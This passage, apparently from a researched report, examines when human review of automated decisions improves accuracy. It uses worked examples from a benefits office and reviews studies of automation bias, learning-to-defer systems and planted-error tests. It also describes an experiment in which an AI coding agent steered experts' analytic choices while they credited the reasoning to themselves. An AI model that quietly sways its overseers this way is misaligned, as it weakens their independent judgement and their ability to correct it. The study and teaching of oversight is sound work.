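Reviewing every decision is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy than reviewing decisions only when people ask. Suppose the office's system makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 30 applicants object, including 6 of the 10 who received wrong decisions. The error rate among the objections is 20%, far above the break-even rate of 2.4%. The same reviewers who would add about 6 errors by checking every file would remove about 2 by checking only these 30. They would also have much more time for each file, so their hit rate would probably rise. A right to human intervention on request can therefore improve accuracy even when compulsory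 review would reduce it.

### Unknown outcomes and wrong targets

People and machines are hard to compare because past decisions hide many of the outcomes. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, or whether a rejected borrower would have repaid the loan. Angelova and colleagues show that the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

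They could estimate the 90% figure because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the outcomes of their cases indicate what would happen if every judge did the same. This works fairly well for bail, where 83% of the defendants in the study were released. A bank that rejects everyone below a fixed credit score has no repayment records for similar applicants. Unless it lends to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accepts some losses, it is largely guessing how accurate its system is for them. The benefits office has an easier task, because a claim under fixed rules has a right answer that an investigator can usually find afterwards.

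A system may also be accurate about the wrong thing. The bail tool predicts arrests, but people commit crimes without being arrested, and the police may arrest some groups more readily than others. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed hearings or only violent offences, and the law in their city told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But sentencing judges may have several aims, so a score that predicts new arrests can't show that their sentences are mistaken. Even the official answer to a factual question can be unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors in the fact-checking study and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

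Supporters of automation can reply that checking individual cases doesn't help if the system is designed to predict the wrong thing. If a hiring system selects people who resemble past employees, a recruiter with the same idea of a good candidate will approve its choices. The organisation has to question what the system predicts before using it, as Green's proposal would require. This is a fair objection to compulsory review, but it also means that high accuracy is no reason to automate until someone has justified what the system predicts.

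### Repeated faults and changing conditions

Reviewers differ in their habits, so an applicant whom one would wrongly refuse may be approved by another, but a fault in an automated system affects everyone it applies to. Suppose 10 of 1,000 benefits applicants work for one large employer, and the system misreads that employer's payslips and wrongly refuses all 10. The overall error rate is only 1%, so by the earlier calculation the office should drop its reviewers. But the error rate among these 10 people is 100%, and a reviewer who compared their payslips with the system's figures could only help them. The office should therefore calculate error rates for different groups as well as overall, though it can do so only for groups it thinks to examine.

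On the other hand, an office can correct a repeated fault much more easily than it can correct a person's erratic judgement. Once someone finds the problem with the payslips, the office can repair the system and reopen all 10 cases. The court in the bail study could not do anything similar for defendants who had appeared before one of the weaker judges, because even the researchers could rarely tell which judges those were.

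Error rates also change. The city in the bail study updated its tool several times to reflect more recent defendants, and stopped using it in early 2020 when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews. In the benefits office, a new rule about rent could raise the system's error rate from 1% to 5% overnight. Human review, which had been making decisions less accurate, would then improve them.

The office could watch for this without reviewing every case. It could independently check a random sample of 500 decisions, which would take half of its reviewers one day. Accurate checks would find about 5 errors at an error rate of 1%, about 12 at the break-even rate and about 25 at 5%. The office would notice a sudden jump at once, and would probably notice a slow rise after a few samples. It would then need people who still knew how to assess a claim, so it could not safely dismiss all its reviewers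 while the system was working well.

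## The view that oversight works if it is designed and tested

People who hold the fourth view think an organisation can change its reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate, which the calculations that favour letting a machine decide alone assume are fixed. If better working arrangements in the benefits office doubled the hit rate from 40% to 80% and halved the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the break-even error rate would fall from about 2.4% to about 0.6%. The same ten people could then usefully check a system that makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions.

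On this view, when reviewers miss errors, the organisation should first look at how it set up their work. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that adding a person to an automated process involves many technical design decisions, and that the resulting failures are often outside the person's control. Supporters share Green's demand for evidence that reviewers are effective, but are more hopeful about what good design can achieve.

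### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. A person can reliably do this only if some available action would prevent the harm (causal power), and the person knows about it (epistemic access), is able to carry it out (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions). The EDPS's TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025) adopts this scheme but calls the third condition "agency".

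Causal power is the power to intervene. Suppose the benefits office sends out refusals at six o'clock, but its payment software processes overrides overnight. If a reviewer clicks "override" at five, the record changes but the applicant still gets a refusal. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". The office can fix this one by holding a file until the override has gone through, and can check the fix by tracing a few overrides each week to the applicant's bank account. A lack of power may also affect how people see the rest of their job. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt less connected to the crash and also less knowledgeable.

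Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the system, the case and the effects of an intervention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into whether the information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. For example, a letter showing that an applicant lost their job last month may be in another department's database, on page 40 of the file, or in plain view of a reviewer who thinks tax records always outweigh letters. The office would have to connect the databases in the first case, redesign the screen in the second and train the reviewer in the third.

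Some information may be unavailable even to an office willing to pay for it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on questions that developers of recruitment software should answer under the AI Act. When such software relies on another company's language model, its developer may lack technical details about that model, and the employer may then struggle to oversee the software. An office buying such software should ask for these details before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another product.

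On the third condition, Sterz and colleagues are mainly concerned with the reviewer's state of mind. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their attention wanders, can't reliably choose an action and follow through. The EDPS is more concerned with fear. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Shorter shifts would help a tired reviewer in the benefits office, but a frightened one needs a rule that overriding in good faith can't harm their pay or promotion.

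Paperwork can also discourage overrides. If reviewers must write a report only when they disagree with the system, agreeing takes less work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting the reason for agreement as well as disagreement. At 30 seconds per reason, a reviewer with 100 files a day would spend 50 minutes on this. Asking for a reason on a random tenth of the agreements would take about five minutes and still make agreement less automatic.

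Fitting intentions are the hardest to inspect. The benefits office may train its staff well but then pay them a bonus based on the number of files they close. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, its managers also gave priority to volume, so many employees processed the notices without proper review. An office can remove volume targets and avoid giving one person conflicting duties, such as filling a vacancy quickly and checking the shortlist for unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, though designers can't prevent ill will.

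Sterz and colleagues also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A reviewer with 25 seconds per file usually lacks the knowledge, so on this account it would be wrong to blame them for most of the errors they miss.

The four conditions almost guarantee success by definition, because someone who can prevent a harm, knows how, is able to act and wants to will usually prevent it. The list therefore can't show that any particular office can achieve effective oversight. It can help find the cause of a failure, but an office could also use it to explain away every failure, since a reviewer who missed an error must have lacked one of the conditions. To avoid this, the office should state in advance what share of errors it expects reviewers to catch, and give up the arrangement if repeated repairs don't achieve it.

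### The EDPS's measures

To meet these conditions, the EDPS advises organisations to give operators stable contracts, fair wages, healthy hours and enough time for the kind of judgement involved. When something goes wrong, the organisation should investigate why the arrangement allowed it instead of blaming the operator. Training should include real examples of the system's failures and practice in responding to them. It should also tell operators which kind of error matters most. In breast screening this is a missed cancer, while at a bank it may be blocking an honest customer's payment.

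Its technical advice begins with choosing a system. For decisions that people find hard to judge independently, such as credit scores, the EDPS sees clear advantages in models that people can follow from start to finish, for example a short set of rules. Explanations added to a more complex model can help, but they can also increase overreliance. The system should detect cases it isn't equipped to handle and pass them to a person. In the EDPS's welfare example, it alerts a reviewer when an applicant's income records conflict with their declared income. Poorly chosen screen colours can also make people accept a decision too hastily.

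For important decisions, the EDPS suggests the four-eyes principle, in which two people examine each case. The second person can review the first person's decision, which leaves time for reflection, or both can judge the case separately, as the AI Act requires for remote biometric identification. The EDPS also wants regular external audits of how much operators rely on the system, and easy ways for affected people to report errors. If the benefits office were misreading one employer's payslips, applicants would probably notice before any auditor did.

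The EDPS collected these measures from other people's work and did not test them together. One study it cites suggests that measures aimed only at reviewers won't be enough. The European Commission's research centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, using one AI system designed to reduce bias and one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. So if managers want a biased result, even a well-trained reviewer may help produce it.

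### Naming the reviewer's role

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price warn in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which the EDPS quotes, that combining people and machines can produce "the worst of both worlds". People slow the algorithm down, while its speed and rigidity keep them from making a considered decision. The scholars want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do, such as correct errors, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, answer for the outcome or deliberately slow the process down.

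These roles need different working conditions. A reviewer who corrects errors in the benefits office needs the file and a few quiet minutes. A reviewer who is there to protect applicants' dignity needs to talk to the woman with the funeral bill, even if the refusal stands. If an office gives both jobs to the same person and measures only files per hour, probably neither will be done well. Naming the role also determines how to measure success. A hit rate is a good measure of error correction, but it doesn't measure whether applicants felt heard.

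### Institutions that distrust their overseers

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows an idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democracies partly because their institutions are built on distrust. Voters can remove officials, and courts can overrule them. Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI:

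- **Justification:** an institution explains why it needs the system and provides evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they don't become dependent on the organisations they examine.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to settle the result.
- **Limited powers:** no oversight body controls everything, and such bodies check one another.
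- **Accountability:** affected people can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** institutions disclose how oversight works and publish the results of tests on overseers.

The principles can conflict. When an auditor leaves after two years, a successor will need months to acquire the same knowledge of the benefits system. Collective decisions can help a great deal, but they are expensive. Suppose three reviewers judge each file separately and the majority decides. If each has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and their errors are independent, the majority has a hit rate of about 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. With 1,000 applications and 50 wrong recommendations, the office would make about 19 wrong decisions instead of 39, but it would need three times the staff. In practice the reviewers would make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Laux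 notes that two people are almost always too few to produce this benefit. If the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification is meant to improve competence, he thinks it should require a third.

Adding overseers can also make each of them less careful. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for describing who monitors what and who can intervene, and applied it to four uses of AI. In the hiring example, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. They recommend separate layers of oversight: people who correct single outputs, people who watch for patterns and can change the system, and people who enforce the rules. For example, a benefits reviewer who finds a misread payslip would correct that claim and report the fault to someone who can repair the software.

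### Systems that learn which cases to pass on

Reviewers could spend more time on each file if the system sent them only the files where they are likely to help. Computer scientists call one way of doing this learning to defer. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. One part of the system predicts the right answer. The other compares the chance that this prediction is correct with the chance that a human expert would be correct, and passes the case to the expert if the expert's chance is at least as high.

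A system can pass a case to a human reviewer only when the reviewer is more likely to be right. If the system is 80% likely to be right about a self-employed applicant and the reviewer is 90% likely, the reviewer gets the file. If the figures for an applicant with one ordinary payslip are 99% and 96%, the system decides. This is better than passing on every case the system is uncertain about, because the reviewer may find those cases even harder. To learn to make this comparison, the system needs past files with the correct answer, the reviewer's answer and the information available at the time.

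Most versions of the method assume that the expert is equally reliable all day, which is often false. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but about 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' own system tracks how often the expert has recently been right and adjusts which cases it passes on. It outperformed standard methods at classifying images, diagnosing chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, though some were modelled on how real people's accuracy changed over time. A benefits office would also find out much more slowly whether its reviewers had been right.

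Workload matters as well. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for passing a case to reviewers depend on how busy they already are, and *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets upper and lower limits on their share of the work. Without an upper limit, a system that performed poorly one day could send reviewers so many difficult files that they again had only 25 seconds for each.

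Learning to defer can't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. If the system misreads one employer's payslips, it may be 99% confident in every wrong refusal and pass none of them to a reviewer. An office that uses this method should also give its reviewers a random sample of the cases that the system would have decided alone.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Whichever arrangement the office chooses, it needs to find out whether reviewers catch errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). With a checklist, an auditor asks whether there is a stop button and whether someone has told the reviewers about automation bias. In an empirical test, researchers observe whether reviewers detect and correct wrong outputs. Checklists are cheap, but an office whose reviewers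 approve outputs without scrutiny could pass one.

The override rate can't replace a test, since a low rate could mean either that the system is excellent or that reviewers approve its decisions without checking them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software security, suggests comparing the rate with the machine's measured error rate. This exposes a reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes, but not one who overrides the wrong cases. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides and at whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

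The most direct test is to plant errors. The office takes files with known answers, like those in a trial before launch, attaches wrong recommendations and mixes them into the ordinary work. Suppose it plants 200 over a month and the reviewers catch 80. That is 40% of the planted errors, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points for the group as a whole. If each of the ten reviewers saw 20 planted errors and caught 8, the margin for any one of them would be about 21 points, which is too wide to rank them.

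Planting errors saves a lot of work when real errors are rare. To find 200 real errors, the office would have to check about 4,000 ordinary files independently if the system is wrong 5% of the time, and about 20,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. But planted errors must resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch every absurd mistake, such as a monthly rent of €90,000, may still miss most subtle ones. The office also can't plant kinds of error it doesn't know about, so it should still check some ordinary files, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the system.

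### When reviewers can see errors but don't override

A hit rate of 40% may have a cause other than a lack of skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to oversight. In this theory, the hit rate depends on the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold. Each file is assumed to arouse some amount of suspicion. Files with wrong recommendations usually arouse more than files with correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the groups, or how well the reviewer can tell them apart. The threshold is the amount of suspicion the reviewer needs before overriding a recommendation.

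To calculate both, the office also needs the false-alarm rate, which it can get from files with recommendations that it knows are right. Suppose reviewers wrongly override 8 out of 800 such files, or 1%. Then

sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.25 and 1% becomes −2.33. The reviewers' sensitivity is therefore −0.25 + 2.33, or about 2.1, where zero would mean they were guessing. Their threshold is about 1.3. A positive threshold means they favour approval, and zero would mean they lean neither way.

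Reviewers with the same hit rate of 40% but a false-alarm rate of 30% would have a sensitivity of only about 0.3. They could hardly tell right recommendations from wrong ones and would need better information or training. The benefits reviewers can tell the difference fairly well but override only when they are very suspicious, so permission to override might help them more than further training.

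Favouring approval isn't always a mistake, however. When only 5% of recommendations are wrong and all errors are equally bad, the best threshold for these reviewers is about 1.4, so they are already close to it. But if they are checking refusals, and a wrong refusal again counts as five times as harmful as a wrong payment, the best threshold is about 0.6. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommended refusals, 50 of them wrong, counting each wrong payment as one unit of harm:

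| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong refusals missed | Wrong payments introduced | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are now | 40% | 1% | 30 | 9.5 | 160 |
| Same sensitivity, readier to override | 65% | 4.6% | 17.4 | 44.1 | 131 |
| Sensitivity raised to 3, same false-alarm rate | 75% | 1% | 12.5 | 9.5 | 72 |

Permission reduces the harm by almost a fifth without teaching anyone anything. A large gain in sensitivity would do much more, but the office would have to find training or information that produces it. Permission is therefore a sensible thing to try first. The office should also ask its reviewers why they hesitate, because the numbers can't distinguish fear of a manager from a reasonable belief that the system is usually right. (The calculation assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong recommendations, which is only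 roughly true of real people.)

### The costs and ethics of planted errors

Reviewing 200 planted files at 4.2 minutes each takes one reviewer 14 hours, or two working days. Preparing realistic files will probably take longer. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that empirical tests need specialist knowledge, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. An office will find it harder to plant an unfair hiring recommendation than a misread payslip if its own experts disagree about what is fair.

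Airport security already uses planted errors routinely. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. This keeps screeners alert as well as testing them. It may also make the test overstate how well people normally perform, because they may look harder when they see errors more often. Ten planted files a day would make little difference to reviewers who already see 50 real errors, but would double the number of errors they see if the system made only 10.

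The most serious ethical risk is that a planted refusal reaches a real person. The office should use invented applicants or altered copies of old files, and block the results from taking effect or entering the system's training data. It would have to remove names and other identifying details from the copies. Time spent on tests also delays real applicants, which is a reason to plant no more files than the measurement requires.

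Reviewers can fairly complain if their employer secretly plants errors to test them. Telling them that test files exist, without saying which ones, removes most of the deception and probably little of the test's value. The office should discuss the scheme with staff representatives and promise not to punish individuals for misses. That promise also protects applicants, because reviewers who lose pay for each planted error they miss can respond by overriding more decisions, including correct ones.

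### Whether good oversight costs more than automation saves

The main objection to this view is that an organisation which met every condition would have little reason to automate. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications a day, and a clerk without the system needs 12 minutes for each. The office would need about 286 clerks. With the system and 4.2 minutes of review per application, it would need 100 people. But if reviewers must reach their own judgement before they see the recommendation, each application takes almost 12 minutes again. Training, audits and planted errors add more work, which eliminates the remaining savings.

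The best reply is that the office doesn't have to review every case equally thoroughly. It could have people spend 12 minutes on each of 20% of the applications and on each of 500 others chosen at random. This would take about 71 people, fewer than the 100 who spend 4.2 minutes on each application. How well it works depends on whether the 20% contain most of the errors.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose a rule for human review before deployment. The method tests possible rules on sample cases, selects the cheapest one that meets a required level of reliability, and checks it on new cases. The paper applies this method to 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit cases, which covered questions such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a CT scan. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability,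 the more accurate one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed only 29.6%. An office that compared only accuracy could therefore buy the system that is more expensive to oversee.

The method of Chatrath and colleagues can also show that none of the review rules meets the target. The objection is then correct for that system, and the office has to improve the system, limit it to easier claims, let people decide, or argue openly that the system's error rate is acceptable without review. If the office can't defend that error rate or afford the reviewers, automation was saving money only because applicants bore the consequences of the errors.

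## Whether people catch the machine's errors

The hit rates given so far for the benefits office, from 30% to 80%, were invented. Researchers have tested how real people respond when a machine is wrong, mostly in medicine and mostly in laboratories. In tests where a hit rate can be calculated, people caught roughly a fifth to three fifths of the errors.

Studies of this kind measure accuracy, fairness or agreement. Accuracy studies compare people's final decisions with answers known to be right, and only these studies can give a hit rate. Fairness studies test, for example, whether a bank's decisions favour men over women, and there may be no right answer for any single applicant. Agreement studies measure how often people do what the machine suggests.

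### Doctors with a failing AI system

In the most recent accuracy study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They told the physicians that the system was 96% accurate, but they had set its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

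The physicians were right 81% of the time on the first ten recordings, so they would have done better by copying the system. On the last ten, where every AI answer was wrong, they were right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Because only two answers were possible, this means they caught 58% of the system's errors.

The first ten recordings also allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The system gave nine right answers and one wrong one, so the physicians' score of 81% means they rejected between about 10% and 21% of its right answers. If their hit rate was already 58%, their false-alarm rate was about 16%. By the break-even formula, physicians like these would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 22% of the time. This fits the later recordings, where the system was wrong at least 40% of the time and the physicians were more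 accurate than it was.

The physicians would have done better still without the system. Half of them answered before seeing the system's answer, and these first answers stayed about equally good throughout. From the eleventh recording on, physicians who had seen the system's answer scored below that level. Physicians' confidence in their own first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians responded to their growing disagreement with the system by doubting themselves.

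Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed.

The study has several limitations. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants could not examine the patient or read a medical history. The system always got worse in the same order, so tiredness might explain part of the decline. The system was wrong on half of the recordings, while the one in the benefits office is wrong on 5% of its cases. People who rarely see an error may stop looking for one, so the hit rate in an ordinary office could well be lower than 58%.

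### Tumours, mammograms and heart valves

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first, then with AI predictions two weeks later. The predictions improved their estimates on average, but in about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, used a similar measure and found rates below 10% in both groups.

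These numbers cover only the people who had the right answer and gave it up. They look much better than a hit rate of 58%, which would mean that people miss 42% of errors, but they leave out everyone who would have been wrong anyway. A benefits office cares about both groups, because an applicant loses the same rent money either way.

Rosbach and colleagues also limited the time for half of the images. The experts didn't abandon right answers more often when hurried, but their mistakes were larger. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

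Experience made a large difference in a 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. They believed that an AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last column of the table applies the break-even formula to the results:

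| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate above which their review would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The inexperienced radiologists would have made the system more accurate only if it had been wrong more than half the time. The last column is probably too harsh, because a rating only one step away from the right one on the scale counts as a mistake. Even so, the fall in accuracy from about 80% to 20% is very large for people judging images they are trained to read. The fake system was wrong on 30% of the images after the first ten, and a radiologist in a real clinic would have had more chances to learn that it was unreliable.

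In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one.

People also reject good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* gave five cardiologists 200 ultrasound scans of the heart, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed valve. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI system flagged every severe case, but their misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when they could see its answers. Most of the remaining mistakes involved a less obvious form of the disease.

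Reviewers therefore need to be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, an ability measured as sensitivity in the signal detection calculation. General trust or distrust doesn't provide it, so the problem is not simply too much trust. A hospital that warned its cardiologists against automation bias might make these results worse.

### Explanations and deciding first

Showing reviewers the machine's reasons may not help them tell good outputs from bad ones. Maia Jacobs and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 220 clinicians, who chose antidepressants for patients described in short texts. Some texts came with an AI recommendation and one of several kinds of explanation. The recommendations did not make the clinicians' choices significantly more accurate, as judged by a consensus of experts. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, the clinicians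 did worse than they had without any AI.

An explanation helps a reviewer if it exposes the mistake. A benefits reviewer who has a payslip for €900 can spot the error in "Refuse, because monthly income is €9,000." "Refuse, because of income and household type" gives the reviewer nothing to check, but makes the refusal sound considered. Either explanation might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act.

Another common proposal is that reviewers should decide before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found some support for it in 2021. They gave 199 people a task about the ingredients of meals, and compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced participants to think, such as making them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong answers, although participants liked the most effective ones least.

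Schlicker and colleagues expected the same from the physicians who classified each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, but it didn't happen. On the last ten recordings, these physicians caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. Many of the physicians who classified the sounds first had the right answer and then changed it. With 24 people in each group, the advantage of seeing the AI's answer first may not hold up in a larger study, but the result counts against the idea that making a first judgement protects people from accepting the errors of a machine they trust.

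This matters for the fourth view because deciding first uses up most of the time that automation saves. An office might still have reviewers decide first on a sample of cases, to record their judgments before they see the system's output rather than to improve accuracy. The office can then count how often reviewers abandon a correct decision after seeing that output.

### Experts who take over an AI agent's choices

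In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study of people who use its own coding agent, Claude Code. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. The participants spent about an hour estimating how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

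The analysis involved four decisions, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each had two defensible options. For each decision, the agent made the best honest case for an option chosen by coin flip, which the participants didn't know. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean it had no influence.

Many participants who followed the agent probably had no opinion of their own to give up. In 77% of the decisions studied in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39% of the decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

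The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the agent may still have influenced the final recommendation through the four earlier decisions. Its preferences on those decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the most common recommendation would have been right for only 61%.

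This study measures agreement, and there were no errors to catch because neither option was wrong. Accepting a competent colleague's suggestion on a close call is also often sensible. The 86% and the radiologists' results therefore don't measure the same failure.

The participants' explanations are more relevant to oversight. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Regulators often ask for reviewers' written reasons to judge whether human involvement is meaningful. On this evidence, a reviewer could give sincere, well-argued reasons for a decision the machine had effectively made.

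The researchers had instructed the agent to take a side, used a single task with artificial data, and registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience. But an agent without instructions also favors certain choices. In a check that Cornelißen reports, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so if many analysts used it, their separate studies would tend to share those choices.

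A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), did include wrong answers. In it, 20 professionals used an AI agent for a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test, but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and finished less as a result, so an employer who counted completed tasks would have rated them as slow.

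### Fairness in hiring and lending

Experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system than an unfair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they picked did well.

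About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" system that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told people which kind they had and showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

Without AI, the professionals tended to prefer women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic system, the preference for women turned into one for men, even though the researchers had warned that relying on this system might lead to discrimination.

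However, even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following its grades. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. The system's weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that summarised the study, takes it as evidence that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

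In this experiment, the generic system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, at about 91% compared with 85%, although the researchers didn't check either figure on fresh data. If recruiters overrode the generic system to keep gender out of the decision, some of those overrides would count as false alarms in an accuracy study. An organisation therefore has to decide what it wants reviewers to correct before it can judge whether they do it well.

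Only a few euros were at stake, and recruiters could make little use of their knowledge of real jobs. In interviews afterwards, some said they were best at judging softer qualities and individual circumstances, which the experiment gave them no chance to do.

### What 106 experiments found on average

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. There were losses on tasks that involved choosing between options, but results were more promising when the task was to create something, such as a text. Explanations of the AI's output made no clear difference.

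The results depended on whether people or the machine did better alone, which matters more than the average. When people were better, adding the machine improved on people alone, but when the machine was better, adding people made the results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI systems have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the second situation has become more common, as the projections from the fact-checking experiment also suggest.

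This strongly supports the third view, although an experiment that gives the person exactly the same information as the machine leaves the person little to add. It is a fair test of a radiologist who sees the same X-ray, but not of a benefits reviewer, who can phone the applicant for information the machine lacks.

### Child-welfare workers who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that people do catch errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020), which studied call workers at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They use the risk-scoring tool that Green also examined. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. The fault was accidental, so the workers were not on guard for an experiment.

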